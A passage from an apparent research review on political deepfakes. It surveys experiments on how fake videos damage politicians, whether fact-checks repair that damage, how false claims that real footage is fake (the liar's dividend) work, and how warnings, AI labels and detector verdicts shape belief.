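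Belief may explain why a clip hurts its target even when viewers doubt it. A viewer who thinks there is a 20% chance that Pelosi said what the clip shows can reasonably think slightly less of her. An average can also hide a split audience, in which most people dismiss the clip and lose no respect for her while a minority believes it and loses a great deal.

But fake footage may influence people even when they don't find it credible. Weikmann and colleagues tested whether credibility explained the fakes' effect on beliefs about von der Leyen and found no significant link. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with harmless content. The researchers gave the presenter of an educational video about viruses a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. Visible flaws lowered the video's credibility, but viewers learned about as much from it. People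 seem able to absorb a video's content while distrusting how it looks. The video's information was accurate, however, so the experiment does not show that people absorb falsehoods as readily.

The finding about supporters also conflicts with the earlier Dutch experiment. Dobber and colleagues found that people who had voted for the Christian Democrats rated the joking politician about the same whether they saw the real clip or the fake (4.95 and 4.89), while other viewers rated him lower after the fake. They suggested that his supporters' loyalty had protected him. Loyal voters may find a five-second joke easier to excuse than an extremist speech. The difference may instead be due to chance, since only 60 people in the Dutch sample had voted for the party.

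### What current generators change

Most of these fakes are poor by the standards of late 2026. The study of Pelosi and Buma came out in March 2026, but its fieldwork took place in 2021, and its fakes used voice actors and had small visual glitches. Wegmann and colleagues collected their data in 2023. Most newer experiments measure whether people can spot a fake rather than whether it persuades them.

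An exception is *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, a June 2026 Utah Valley University study by Amacher, Banner and colleagues. The researchers asked 632 Americans how they would vote on an invented ballot measure about housing assistance. Each participant then watched one of four videos, real or AI-generated, for or against the measure, and answered again. The researchers did not mention AI until they had measured opinions. The real and AI-generated videos did not differ significantly in how far they moved opinions, and viewers rated the speakers about equally credible.

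Only 16.4% of the people who saw an AI-generated video identified it as a deepfake, even after the researchers raised the possibility, and 58.7% thought it was real. Participants in the Irish experiment did much better, but the comparison is loose because they judged stories about politicians they knew, and a shocking claim is easier to recognize as fake than a dull argument about housing.

Amacher and colleagues conclude that deepfakes influence voters as effectively as real media, but their measure of opinion change can't support this. They took the absolute difference between each person's first and second answers, so a viewer who turned against the proposal after a video in its favour counts the same as one the video persuaded. The study also had no group that watched no video, and some people change their answers simply because they are asked twice. The two groups would still have matched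 if neither kind of video had persuaded anyone.

Confidence seems to have made no difference to accuracy, although the report also states that the most confident viewers were the most likely to be wrong. Among viewers of AI-generated videos who were very or extremely confident, 58% were wrong and 16% were right, almost exactly the figures for all viewers of such videos.

The videos in this study also presented arguments rather than invented events. Amacher and colleagues call any AI-made or AI-altered video a deepfake, but comparing a synthetic speaker with a real one who gives the same arguments tests whether voters mind a synthetic messenger, not how they would react to a faked video of a confession or a bribe.

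*Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) describes a November experiment that used clips from the best recent generators. The researchers made videos on health, the environment and entertainment with OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney, then matched 21 of them with real footage of similar scenes. People who overestimated their ability to tell the two apart were also more inclined to share the clips. The experiment did not measure whether anyone changed their mind about the topics.

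Belief in fakes should rise as their flaws disappear. In Ireland, paying for a better tool raised false memories from 14% to 25%, and Wegmann and colleagues found that flaws made a video less credible. Damage to reputations may rise less, because even clumsy fakes that viewers doubted already caused it. A perfect fake should have no more effect than genuine footage of the same event. For a bribe or a racist outburst, that upper limit could be quite high, and none of these studies has measured it with a current generator.

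### Whether a fact-check repairs the damage

The two largest studies of corrections had different results. Dan found that a journalistic fact-check substantially reduced the damage to the innocent politician and sometimes eliminated it. In the study of Pelosi and Buma, viewers who read a fact-check right after the fake became even less likely to believe it, but their opinion of the politician did not recover.

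The choice of outcome does not explain the disagreement. The two findings would be compatible if Dan had measured only belief, but Dan found recovery in attitudes, emotions and voting intentions. Timing doesn't obviously explain it either, since the fact-checks for Pelosi and Buma came immediately, when an impression should be easiest to correct.

The stimuli differ more. Weikmann and colleagues point out that Dan's politician was fictitious. Viewers knew little about him beyond what the experiment told them, so once a fact-check had discredited the scandal, they had hardly anything left to hold against him. Americans, by contrast, had known Pelosi for decades. A fake that upsets one of her supporters may leave a bad feeling that doesn't depend on any particular false belief, so correcting the belief would not remove it.

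The wording of the fact-checks may matter as well. Petrova says the ones for Pelosi and Buma refuted the claims in the videos point by point. Someone can accept that a speech about the riot was wrong on every point and still associate it with Pelosi. A fact-check showing that a bribe never took place clears the politician directly. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by writing both kinds of fact-check for a famous politician and an invented one, then asking participants about them a week later.

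The more relevant result depends on whom the fake targets. Presidents and party leaders resemble Pelosi, and for them the failure of fact-checks matters less than it seems, since the damage mostly faded within days. Candidates for a council or state legislature are closer to Dan's invented politician. Voters may know nothing else about them, so a fake could do more harm, but a prompt fact-check could also do more good.

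Murphy and colleagues give a little support to the optimistic view. They told participants the truth at the end of the first session and questioned 300 of them again a week later. They found no lasting change in beliefs or memories, and Hedrih reports that 86% to 92% could by then identify the fake story from the first session. But everyone had been told the truth, so there was no comparison group to show whether ordinary forgetting over the week would have had the same result.

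People are much worse at remembering corrections when they see many similar clips. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), participants judged videos from two older research collections, learned the right answer for each, and judged the same videos again. Accuracy rose only from 63% to 68% on one collection and from 60% to 68% on the other. Voters may therefore remember that one famous video was a hoax but forget the verdicts on 30 minor ones.

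All of these corrections came after the clip. Warnings shown before or beside a clip have another drawback. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that a warning lowered belief in both real and fake videos.

### From one forced viewing to an election

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to watch a clip. This is a good way to learn how a fake affects people who watch it, but not who would watch it without being paid.

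The people most likely to see an anti-Pelosi video in their feeds are presumably those who already dislike her, and their opinions hardly moved in the experiment. Her supporters' opinions moved most, but outside a survey they might never see the clip or might scroll past it. Random assignment gives both groups the same exposure, so the average effect probably overstates what would happen on a platform. Targeting the fake at supporters could reverse this, which is why the 24 devout voters in the Dutch study deserve a proper follow-up. Many fakes also reach few people, and deepfake posts in Canada's 2025 campaign drew fewer views than other posts, according to *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025).

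An experiment on chatbots suggests that persuasion can have a much smaller effect in ordinary life than in a survey. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), people talked once to a chatbot that openly argued against their view on universal basic income. Their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, slightly more than the Dutch politician's rating fell after the fake joke. The researchers also gave people a chatbot that covertly worked similar arguments into conversations over eight weeks. They estimated that this would change the vote by one percentage point, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect might be zero. The two chatbots differed in more than setting, since only one was open about persuading, and both used text rather than video, so the same reduction can't be assumed for deepfakes.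 Still, the result is a reason to distrust any forecast that multiplies a survey effect by a number of views.

Repetition could have the opposite effect. A second viewing of the fake Pelosi speech increased the damage among Americans but did not make the speech more believable. A study of 8,070 people in eight countries seems to contradict the finding on belief. NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* (2025) reports that people who had already seen a viral deepfake, such as one in which Kim Kardashian appears to admit manipulating people for money, were more likely to believe its claim. The researchers attribute this to the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe what is familiar. But they did not control who had seen the video earlier. Platforms show such clips to people who like that kind of content, and those people may have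 been readier to believe it from the start. The American study is better evidence because its researchers controlled the repetition, though it tested only two viewings of one rather absurd clip.

Months of exposure may matter more than a second viewing. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes an experiment during the 2024 American campaign that encouraged young adults to follow particular video creators and paid some of them for correct answers in fortnightly quizzes about those creators. A comparison group followed creators who avoided politics. Among participants in the paid quizzes, those who followed progressive-minded creators became more politically engaged and moved to the left on policy. The creators were real people giving their own views to an audience that had come to know them. If synthetic media ever shifts opinion on a large scale, a trusted account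 that posts subtle fakes for months seems a more likely route than one sensational clip, but none of the deepfake experiments has tested this.

A survey also removes most competing messages. In a campaign, the target denies the clip, allies and reporters respond, and other news replaces it within a day or two. Barari and colleagues came closest to these conditions by placing their fake in a feed of real stories about the same primary. Rival messages should usually weaken a fake's effect, but they can strengthen it when opponents repeat the accusation or when people who missed the clip learn of it from the denial.

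None of these experiments observed an actual vote. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much reach and fading matter. Suppose a fake lowers support for a candidate by five points among the people who watch it, one voter in ten watches it, and a quarter of the effect remains on polling day. The candidate loses 5 × 0.1 × 0.25, or about 0.13 points, which is one vote in 800. If the fake comes out the night before and none of the effect fades, the loss is half a point. Either loss would decide only a very close race. The experiments estimate the drop in support among viewers, with a wide margin of error, and provide some evidence about fading, but they don't measure how many voters would watch a fake.

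Researchers could fill the gap by releasing fakes into a real campaign, but that would deceive voters. Dobber and colleagues stressed that their experiment did not take place during an election, and for ethical reasons Ternovski and colleagues decided not to make a deepfake of the Republican politician Mitt Romney. Researchers also have to tell participants the truth afterwards, so they cannot measure how an uncorrected fake affects people over months.

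## Experiments on calling real footage fake

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the first experiments on the subject. There were five, run between February 2021 and November 2022 with 15,287 American participants in all. The drop in opposition from 44% to about a third, mentioned earlier, comes from one of them.

Each participant learned of a real offensive remark by a politician, usually about race, ethnicity or gender. According to *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”*, the politicians were the Democrats Jesse Jackson and John Murtha and the Republicans Tim James and Todd Akin. None still held or sought office, so the study could not affect an election. Most participants read a transcript of the remark. In two of the five studies, about 3,500 people instead watched a clip of around ten seconds.

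The politician then either stayed silent or issued one of two denials, which the researchers had invented. One appealed to general confusion, which Williamson paraphrases in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* as "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The other blamed enemies and called on friends ("my opponents would say anything to hurt me"). In both denials, the politician told people who had read the transcript that the story was false and misleading, and people who had watched the clip that it was a deepfake. Everyone then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

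Both denials raised support when used against text. Pooled across four studies, the gain compared with silence was 0.17 standard deviations for the confusion denial and 0.21 for the enemies denial. The gain was significant in seven of the eight separate tests.

Both denials raised average support in every group, although Schiff and colleagues had expected the enemies denial to work mainly on the politician's own party and the confusion denial mainly on independents. But people's responses differed in a way the averages don't show. The table gives the shares who said they would or would not support the politician in the November 2022 study, in which participants read the transcript. The rest were undecided.

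| Reader's party | Politician silent | Confusion denial | Enemies denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the politician's | 23% for, 33% against | 40% for, 21% against | 36% for, 16% against |
| Independent | 11% for, 58% against | 13% for, 46% against | 14% for, 47% against |
| The other party | 3% for, 87% against | 6% for, 82% against | 4% for, 86% against |

The denials won back members of the politician's own party. Independents mostly went from opposing him to being undecided. Hardly any members of the other party changed sides, although the share who strongly refused to support him fell from 72% to 55% after the confusion denial and 59% after the enemies denial. A denial like this would therefore help more in a primary than in a general election, where the politician also needs people who already disliked him.

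### Support without disbelief

The obvious explanation is that the denial made people doubt the scandal. The evidence for this is mixed. In three of the studies, the denials did not significantly change belief in the scandal. Schiff and colleagues suspected that their question was unclear, since "the story about the politician" could mean either the scandal or the denial. In the last study they asked whether the politician "really said" the exact words. Of those who had seen no denial, 44% believed that he had, compared with 36% after the confusion denial and 35% after the enemies denial. (That this 44% matches the earlier figure for opposition is a coincidence.)

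People can become more willing to support a politician without becoming much less sure of what he did. They may like that he fights back, or may use his denial to excuse a loyalty they already had. In the second study, participants who said they believed the confusion denial were just as likely to believe the scandal as those who did not, so it is hard to treat the survey answers as settled beliefs.

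It is also unclear how much the dividend depends on misinformation. In October 2021, Schiff and colleagues compared the confusion denial with a flat denial and an apology in response to a text report. The confusion denial produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but only 0.06 more than the flat denial, a difference that could easily be chance. These results do not establish that talk of fake news works better than "I never said that", which politicians have always been able to say. The study also didn't include video, while Chesney and Citron were worried about recordings, against which a flat denial used to be hopeless.

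The denials did not lower trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the confusion denial than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the reporters were right. Only 23% to 33% of participants who saw no denial trusted the media, so trust had little room to fall. Each participant saw only one or two denials, so the studies did not test the effect of years of such denials.

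### How well video resists a denial

Only one of the four tests against video found a significant gain in support. In February 2021, neither denial raised support significantly. When Schiff and colleagues repeated the experiment in November 2022, the enemies denial raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but the confusion denial did not raise it significantly. They conclude that claims of deepfakes are, on the whole, unpersuasive.

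The supplement gives some reason to be less confident. It reports a planned analysis that combines the two denials and leaves out the question about donations, which few people say yes to. In the November 2022 data, this analysis finds a statistically significant gain of 0.11 against video, compared with 0.23 against text. On the same measure, the separate estimates against video were 0.15 for the enemies denial and 0.06 for the confusion denial, each with a margin of error of about 0.10. These margins overlap a lot, so the estimates don't establish that blaming enemies works against video and sowing confusion does not. By late 2022, a deepfake claim worked perhaps half as well against video as a denial did against text.

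Between the two studies, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. The second study also came just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and used a different pool of paid respondents. Schiff and colleagues can't tell which of these differences mattered.

The wording of the denials may also have made them more believable for text than for video. Someone can deny a written report just by saying it is wrong, but calling a clip a deepfake means claiming that somebody went to the trouble of making one. In 2021 it was hard to believe that anyone would do that for an embarrassing remark by a retired politician, but it is much easier to believe now. Williamson warns that the experiments predate the spread of deepfake tools, and Schiff and colleagues have suggested that false claims of deepfakes may become more effective as awareness grows.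 Video was probably harder to deny partly because it was hard to fake, and of the factors involved, that one has changed the fastest.

### A deepfake claim against an apology

A smaller German experiment found that a false deepfake claim can work very well. Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, recruited participants online in early 2024 and kept 182 after removing careless answers. Most were students, and the average age was 30. Each watched a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring words in a speech. The politician was either Dade Phelan, then the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, or Robin Comey, a Democrat in Connecticut. The researchers asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician had been drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which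 the politician either called the clip a deepfake or apologised.

Participants rated Phelan's leadership ability at 4.39 on a seven-point scale after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology. Comey's ratings were 4.07 and 3.01. The deepfake claim's average gain over the apology was 1.22 points, about one standard deviation and roughly five times the gain that Schiff and colleagues found for text reports.

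Participants also rated whether the clip was technically manipulated, from 1 (it was not) to 7 (it was), with 4 meaning undecided. The deepfake claim raised the average for Phelan's clip from 4.09 to 5.21 and for Comey's from 3.32 to 4.12, so it led people to suspect Phelan's clip but only left them unsure about Comey's. People who had just read an apology for what Phelan's clip showed were still undecided, on average, about whether it was real, which is perhaps more worrying. However, some participants may have taken "manipulated" to include ordinary editing.

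Grohmann and colleagues estimated that 0.20 points of the 1.22-point gain in leadership ratings came from the belief that the clip was manipulated. The estimate is correlational because the researchers could not randomly assign the belief, but it suggests that most of the gain had other causes.

The liar's advantage most likely comes from the apology. Viewers rated the politician's competence and reliability, and a politician who apologises confirms having been drunk at work. Without the apology, a viewer might have put the slurring down to illness or exhaustion. The liar may therefore look good only because confessing does so much damage. The experiment can't show whether lying works better than saying nothing, which is what Schiff and colleagues tested in their video experiments. Grohmann and colleagues recommend adding a group in which the politician stays silent.

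But this can't be the whole explanation. When Schiff and colleagues compared a denial with an apology in response to a text report, the gap was only 0.10 standard deviations. Apologising for an offensive remark may show some decency, so the kind of scandal probably matters. Familiarity may matter too, since people tend to believe what they have come across before. Participants found half of the clips in the American experiments somewhat familiar, whereas the Germans were seeing both politicians for the first time and had no vote or party loyalty at stake. Slurred speech is also easy to fake by slowing down ordinary footage.

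Although the sample is small, the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, because the margin of error around 1.22 runs from about 0.9 to 1.6. But the sample cannot support a claim about voters in general, let alone voters judging someone they know. The German result may be the better guide to a newly leaked clip of an obscure council member, while the American one is probably better for a famous politician whose clip has been on television for days. Both studies predate the current video generators, and the German data are the more recent.

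### When someone else calls the clip fake

People other than the person in a clip can also claim that it is fake. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed 788 Dutch adults a genuine video of Frans Timmermans of the European Commission speaking about climate policy. Some participants then read one of two invented fact-checks. One said that the video contained inaccurate claims, and the other said that it was a deepfake that the "climate lobby" had manipulated to hide the truth.

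People who read either version found the real video less credible than people who read no fact-check. The main experiment presents its averages in a chart, so these figures come from a pretest with 108 people. Credibility averaged 4.37 out of 7 without a fact-check, 3.84 after the claim of inaccuracy and 3.78 after the claim of a deepfake. In the main experiment, credibility was still lower three days later. It also fell when participants read the fact-check three days after watching the video, which is closer to how such accusations arrive in practice.

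People found the deepfake accusation less believable than the accusation of inaccuracy, yet it did about as much damage, so an accusation seems to do harm even when its audience does not really accept it. Clumsy fakes have similarly been found to hurt politicians even when viewers doubt them. The deepfake accusation did the most damage among people who thought climate change was urgent, who would normally be the most inclined to believe Timmermans, just as the fake Pelosi speech did the most damage among her supporters.

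The false fact-checks did not change support for the policy that Timmermans was defending. So people can lose confidence in a clip without changing their minds about its subject, much as Americans became more willing to support a politician without becoming less sure of the scandal. Hameleers and Marquart's result also calls for a little caution. In the first round, two groups that had seen the same video and not yet seen any fact-check differed significantly in how credible they found it, so differences of that size can evidently arise by chance.

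### Whether checking removes the liar's gain

In Schiff and colleagues' second study, some participants read about the scandal and the confusion denial, then a fact-check from an unnamed non-partisan organisation saying it had found evidence that the politician did make the comments as originally reported. The denial alone raised support by 0.077 standard deviations compared with silence. With the fact-check added, this gain disappeared, and support was 0.012 standard deviations lower than after silence.

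This is encouraging, but the test was weak. The gain of 0.077 was only borderline significant and was the smallest effect the paper reports for the confusion denial against text, so the fact-check had little to remove. The researchers did not test a fact-check after a denial of video, or after the enemies denial, which gives partisans a reason to distrust whoever checks the claim. In a real campaign, the politician would also respond to the fact-check, and many voters would never see it. At the end of the survey, the researchers offered participants links about spotting false news, and fewer than 2% clicked on one.

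Even if the result is right, it does not remove the temptation to lie. The exposed liar ended up level with a politician who had said nothing, so the denial cost him nothing. Let *g* be the liar's gain among people who hear only the denial, *c* the loss among people who also see the fact-check, and *r* the share of the audience who see it. Lying then beats silence whenever

(1 − *r*)*g* > *rc*

With the study's figures of 0.077 for *g* and 0.012 for *c*, a false denial benefits the politician unless the fact-check reaches about 87% of the people who heard it. Since 0.012 is too small to distinguish from zero, the true threshold could be 100%. To deter a false denial, a fact-check would have to make voters punish the politician for lying as well as for the original remark. The fact-check in this study only confirmed that the politician had made the remark, and a blunter one might work better.

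Dan's experiment does not settle this. Its fact-checks repaired the reputation of a politician whom a fake had smeared, but they supported his own account, so people who liked him had good reason to accept them. When a politician falsely calls real footage fake, the fact-check contradicts him.

None of these experiments gave participants a detector's verdict on a real clip after its subject had called it fake. A detector could help there only if viewers took a clean result as good evidence that the clip was real, and they might not, since it comes as a percentage from software they have never heard of. In the Dutch experiment, an invented fact-check worked much like a false positive, and viewers rated the video less credible for at least three days. This suggests that a false positive would help a liar, at least by making the clip less credible. A test would need to show some people the clean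 verdict and others the false alarm, and measure whether the false alarm lowers the clip's credibility more than the clean verdict raises it.

### Warnings and general distrust

In two experiments in 2020, Ternovski and colleagues studied doubt that arises without anyone falsely calling footage fake. They placed a warning above political clips, telling viewers that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes and that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said. They did not tell viewers that the clip itself was fake.

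The 1,396 participants in the first experiment watched an actor playing a candidate who would make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before using conventional medicine. Half saw the original recording and half saw a deepfake of it. On a seven-point scale, the warning raised participants' belief that the clip was a deepfake by 0.5 points for the fake and 0.73 points for the real recording. The difference between these increases was not significant, but a useful warning should have raised that belief more for the fake. Participants who got no warning could not tell the two versions apart either.

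In the second experiment, 1,925 people who knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican watched a real clip from a 2002 debate in which he promised to protect "a woman's right to choose". The warning raised the share who agreed that the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. It also reduced the share who correctly said that Romney had once supported women's access to abortion by 14 percentage points.

A quarter of unwarned viewers called a real clip a deepfake, but that share doesn't measure everyday distrust. The researchers had picked the clip because it clashed with what most people knew about Republicans, and viewers with little else to go on have some reason to doubt a surprising clip. Asking whether a video is a deepfake also suggests to viewers that it might be one. To limit this, Ternovski and colleagues first asked whether viewers were convinced that the politician believed what he said,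 and asked about deepfakes directly only at the end. The effects on the indirect questions were in the same direction but smaller.

A bigger problem is that the word "WARNING" appeared directly above the video, so viewers would naturally take it to be about that video. The experiment may therefore be better evidence about vague labels than about years of news stories on deepfakes, which people hear at other times and in other places. Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge that the effect might fade with time between a warning and a clip, but add that people outside the experiment receive many warnings. They did not measure the effect of either delay or repetition.

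This result fits poorly with the American scandal experiments. A warning that deepfakes exist made people doubt a real video, but a politician who said much the same thing to excuse himself gained little or nothing when the evidence against him was a video. The studies measured different outcomes, belief that the video was fake in one and support for the politician in the other, but the source of the claim probably matters too. An accused politician has an obvious motive for saying that nobody can know what is true, while a warning from computer scientists seems neutral. A false denial might therefore work best on people whom somebody else has already warned, which would be close to Chesney and Citron's prediction that the liar's dividend grows with public education. None of these experiments has tested a warning followed by a denial.

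People may doubt footage less in a setting where others have vouched for it. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* describes a mock trial from September 2023, in which researchers showed jurors a recorded fictional case built around a real video of an airstrike in Yemen. In their deliberations, the jurors generally took such footage to be authentic. This fits Habgood-Coote's view that trust in recordings rests on the practices around them, because jurors see footage that others have vouched for rather than an anonymous clip in a feed. But this was one exercise with an invented case, held before good video generators were widely available.

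### What polls can show

Opinion polls could track general distrust, but the ones that get quoted mostly measure worry about fakes. In August 2023, 85% of Americans told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned about misleading deepfakes, according to Goldstein and Lohn. In 2026, 85% of respondents to an NPR, PBS and Marist poll said that AI-generated political content was likely to spread misleading information during the midterms, according to Gettysburg Connection's *AI deepfakes are a growing concern in 2026 political campaigns*. The questions differ, so the matching figures don't show that opinion has stayed the same. They also don't show that people have stopped believing real recordings, since a person can be very worried about deepfakes and still believe everything on the evening news.

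Worry about altered media was also close to its maximum before generative AI arrived. Schiff and colleagues cite a 2019 Pew survey in which 90% of Americans said that altered video and images cause confusion, which leaves little room to measure a further rise. Questions about trusting "the media" are no better for measuring this, because people answer them with particular channels and politics in mind. In the German experiment, the deepfake claim did not lower trust in the media. Participants who thought the clip was manipulated did trust the media a little less (a correlation of −0.20), possibly because distrustful people are more inclined to call a clip fake.

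Asking people directly whether they doubt videos would be an improvement, but people can misjudge their own judgement, as the overconfident viewers in *Sure Enough to Share?* did. Someone who tells a pollster that they no longer believe anything they see online may well believe the next clip that suits them.

A better survey would show people the same set of real and fake clips every year and record how many of the real ones they reject. Including fakes would show whether people had become better at telling real from fake or just more suspicious. The Romney clip would be a good choice because there is already a 2020 figure for comparison.

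## Experiments on labels, warnings and detector verdicts

A vague warning that deepfakes exist makes people doubt real clips as well as fake ones. Labels, provenance notes and detector verdicts should work better because they give viewers a reason to doubt one particular item and no other. But they help only if viewers give them the right weight. In the experiments, viewers often gave them too little weight when judging a person in a clip, and treated them as evidence about whether a claim was true, which many of them are not.

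### Confessions with a warning attached

For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) invented a local official, John Carter, and made a one-minute video in which a hidden camera seems to catch him admitting to a bribe. Their *Seeing is Believing* prints the full transcript, in which he adds that the police can't prove anything because "it was all in cash". They filmed an actor as Carter, then made a deepfake by swapping in another actor's face.

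In November 2022, 75 Americans watched a deepfake after reading a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". Another 100 watched the real version with slot-machine noise over the incriminating words, so they had no evidence either way. Everyone rated whether Carter was guilty from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The warned viewers averaged 0.87 and the others −0.40, a large gap of 0.96 standard deviations. Of the warned viewers, 53% thought Carter guilty and gave the video as a reason, compared with 12% of the others. The warned viewers also thought him less fit for public office.

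Of the 75 warned viewers, 52 said they thought the video was a deepfake. Their average guilt rating was also 0.87, and 28 of them still concluded from the video that Carter was guilty.

The second experiment, with 275 people in April 2023, added the real confession and a general warning to be aware that deepfakes exist.

| Video | Warning | Average guilt rating | Judged Carter guilty because of the video |
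|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | None | 2.14 | 87% |
| Fake | General | 0.73 | 63% |
| Fake | Specific | 0.62 | 47% |
| Real | None | 2.18 | 90% |
| Real | General | 1.49 | 82% |
| Real | Specific (false) | 1.29 | 66% |
| Real, key words obscured | None | −0.29 | 10% |

The specific warning removed a little over 60% of the fake's effect on guilt ratings, leaving a gap of 0.60 standard deviations. The general warning did almost as well, even though it didn't make viewers any more likely to think that the clip was fake. On the same scale from −3 to +3, they rated the fake 0.27 for fakeness without a warning, 0.18 after the general one and 1.88 after the specific one. The specific warning therefore did much more to convince viewers that the video was fake, but lowered their ratings of Carter's guilt only slightly further. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using general warnings at all, because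 the general warning also weakened the effect of the real confession.

The third experiment, with 223 people in Britain in September 2024, used a fully AI-generated video of an invented vegan influencer who confesses to eating a burger. The specific warning cut the share who believed the confession on the basis of the video from 88% to 56%. Only 30 of the 50 warned viewers thought the video was a deepfake, and half of those 30 still believed what she said.

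The viewers counted as knowing the video was fake included those who had answered only "maybe yes", and somebody who thinks a confession may be fake also thinks it may be real. The result therefore does not establish that about half of people will convict someone on evidence they know to be forged. Many of these viewers also did not rely on the warning. Of the 52 in the first experiment who believed the video was fake, 32 pointed to something in the video itself, such as visual flaws, and 22 mentioned the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge that, because the man in the video was fictional, some participants may have answered as they would about a character in a film. Participants' written explanations showed no sign of this, but the experiment cannot rule it out.

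The finding held up in a larger test. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a synthetic witness on a podcast accuse an invented politician of being the driver. The warning was blunter than Clark and Lewandowsky's because it added that the content was "likely to be false". Warned viewers rated the politician less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but more guilty than people who had not heard the accusation.

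The first experiment's scoring exaggerated that last gap. Part of the guilt score came from written summaries, and a summary that did not mention the politician got the lowest score. A viewer who wrote that an unconfirmed video had accused him therefore scored as more suspicious of him than someone who had never heard of the accusation. But the second experiment used only ratings and found the same pattern.

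Spearing and colleagues also tried to strengthen the warning by discrediting the witness. In one version a voice-over introduced her as a respected local doctor, and in another as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The bad introduction lowered guilt ratings, but the warning then had less effect, presumably because viewers already believed the video less. Together, the warning and the bad introduction removed only about half of the effect that the video had with a respected witness and no warning.

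One explanation is that people dislike an incomplete story. The case had a victim and a fleeing car but no other suspect, so ruling out the politician left nobody to blame. If this is right, a notice explaining what really happened should work better than one that only labels the video as fake. But many fakes, such as a video of an invented bribe, have no real event to explain.

### Two jobs for one label

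Platforms mostly use *process* labels, which describe how an item was made, rather than *harm* labels, which warn viewers that it may mislead them. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared the two in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post containing an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading.

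In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23, although the difference between "False" and "AI-generated" could be chance. The wording mattered more for sharing. "AI-generated" hardly changed how likely people said they were to share the post (−0.04, with a margin of error of about 0.11), while the three labels that did not mention AI all reduced it. In the second experiment, a label saying both that the image was AI-generated and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. The "AI-generated" label alone again had no significant effect on sharing.

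A process label could therefore inform people while doing little to slow a falsehood. But viewers don't separate these two purposes. In the second experiment, they said the "AI-generated" label helped them judge whether the post was true more than a label saying that it "could mislead people" did. The confusion was harmless here because every post was misleading, but for the same reason, a label that made people doubt every post it was attached to would have looked completely successful.

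Adding a harm message does not always help either. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed Instagram-style posts to 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. A plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief that the pictured event had happened by 0.27 standard deviations. A label headed "Misleading", which also disclosed the use of AI, lowered it by 0.28. Viewers may have taken any label as a sign of trouble. In *Combating deepfakes*, Zheng, Gui and Ou (2026) found that wording did affect the self-reported behaviour of 317 Chinese social media users. More concrete warnings reduced engagement with deepfakes and made people more inclined to check them.

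### True items that lose credibility

Process labels can reduce trust in accurate content as well as false content. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The experiments used news headlines rather than video. Half of the headlines were true and half were false, and ChatGPT had written half of each group. In the first experiment, an AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.7 points out of 100, with similar losses for true and false headlines. A "False" label on false headlines lowered them by 9.3 points. Headlines written by journalists but deliberately mislabelled as AI-generated lost about as much as those written by ChatGPT.

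The second experiment showed why. The label had no significant effect when participants learned that "AI-generated" meant that a journalist had written the article and AI had polished it, or that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. It lowered ratings only when they learned that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, or when they got no explanation. People who get no explanation evidently assume that AI chose the topic and wrote everything.

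Meta changed its label from "Made with AI" to the vaguer "AI info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their photographs. Altay and Gilardi's result suggests that a vaguer label leaves people more room to assume the worst. Explaining why AI was used may help. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), Li and Lu found that people responded better to a generated news image when the publisher's stated reason was protecting someone's privacy than when it was saving money. Generated images still lowered trust in the organisation compared with photographs.

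Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) ran the most complete experiment on images, reported in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 posts, which paired true and false claims with photographs and AI images in equal numbers. One group saw no labels, and another saw a correct "AI-Generated" label on every AI image. For a third group, the researchers mislabelled a third of the posts, leaving some AI images unlabelled and labelling some photographs as AI-generated.

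Participants mostly used the label to decide whether a claim was true. Labels helped them reject false claims with AI images, raising correct answers from 82% to 85%, but also made them less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with ordinary photographs. If labels had made people think harder, their judgements should have improved in all three cases.

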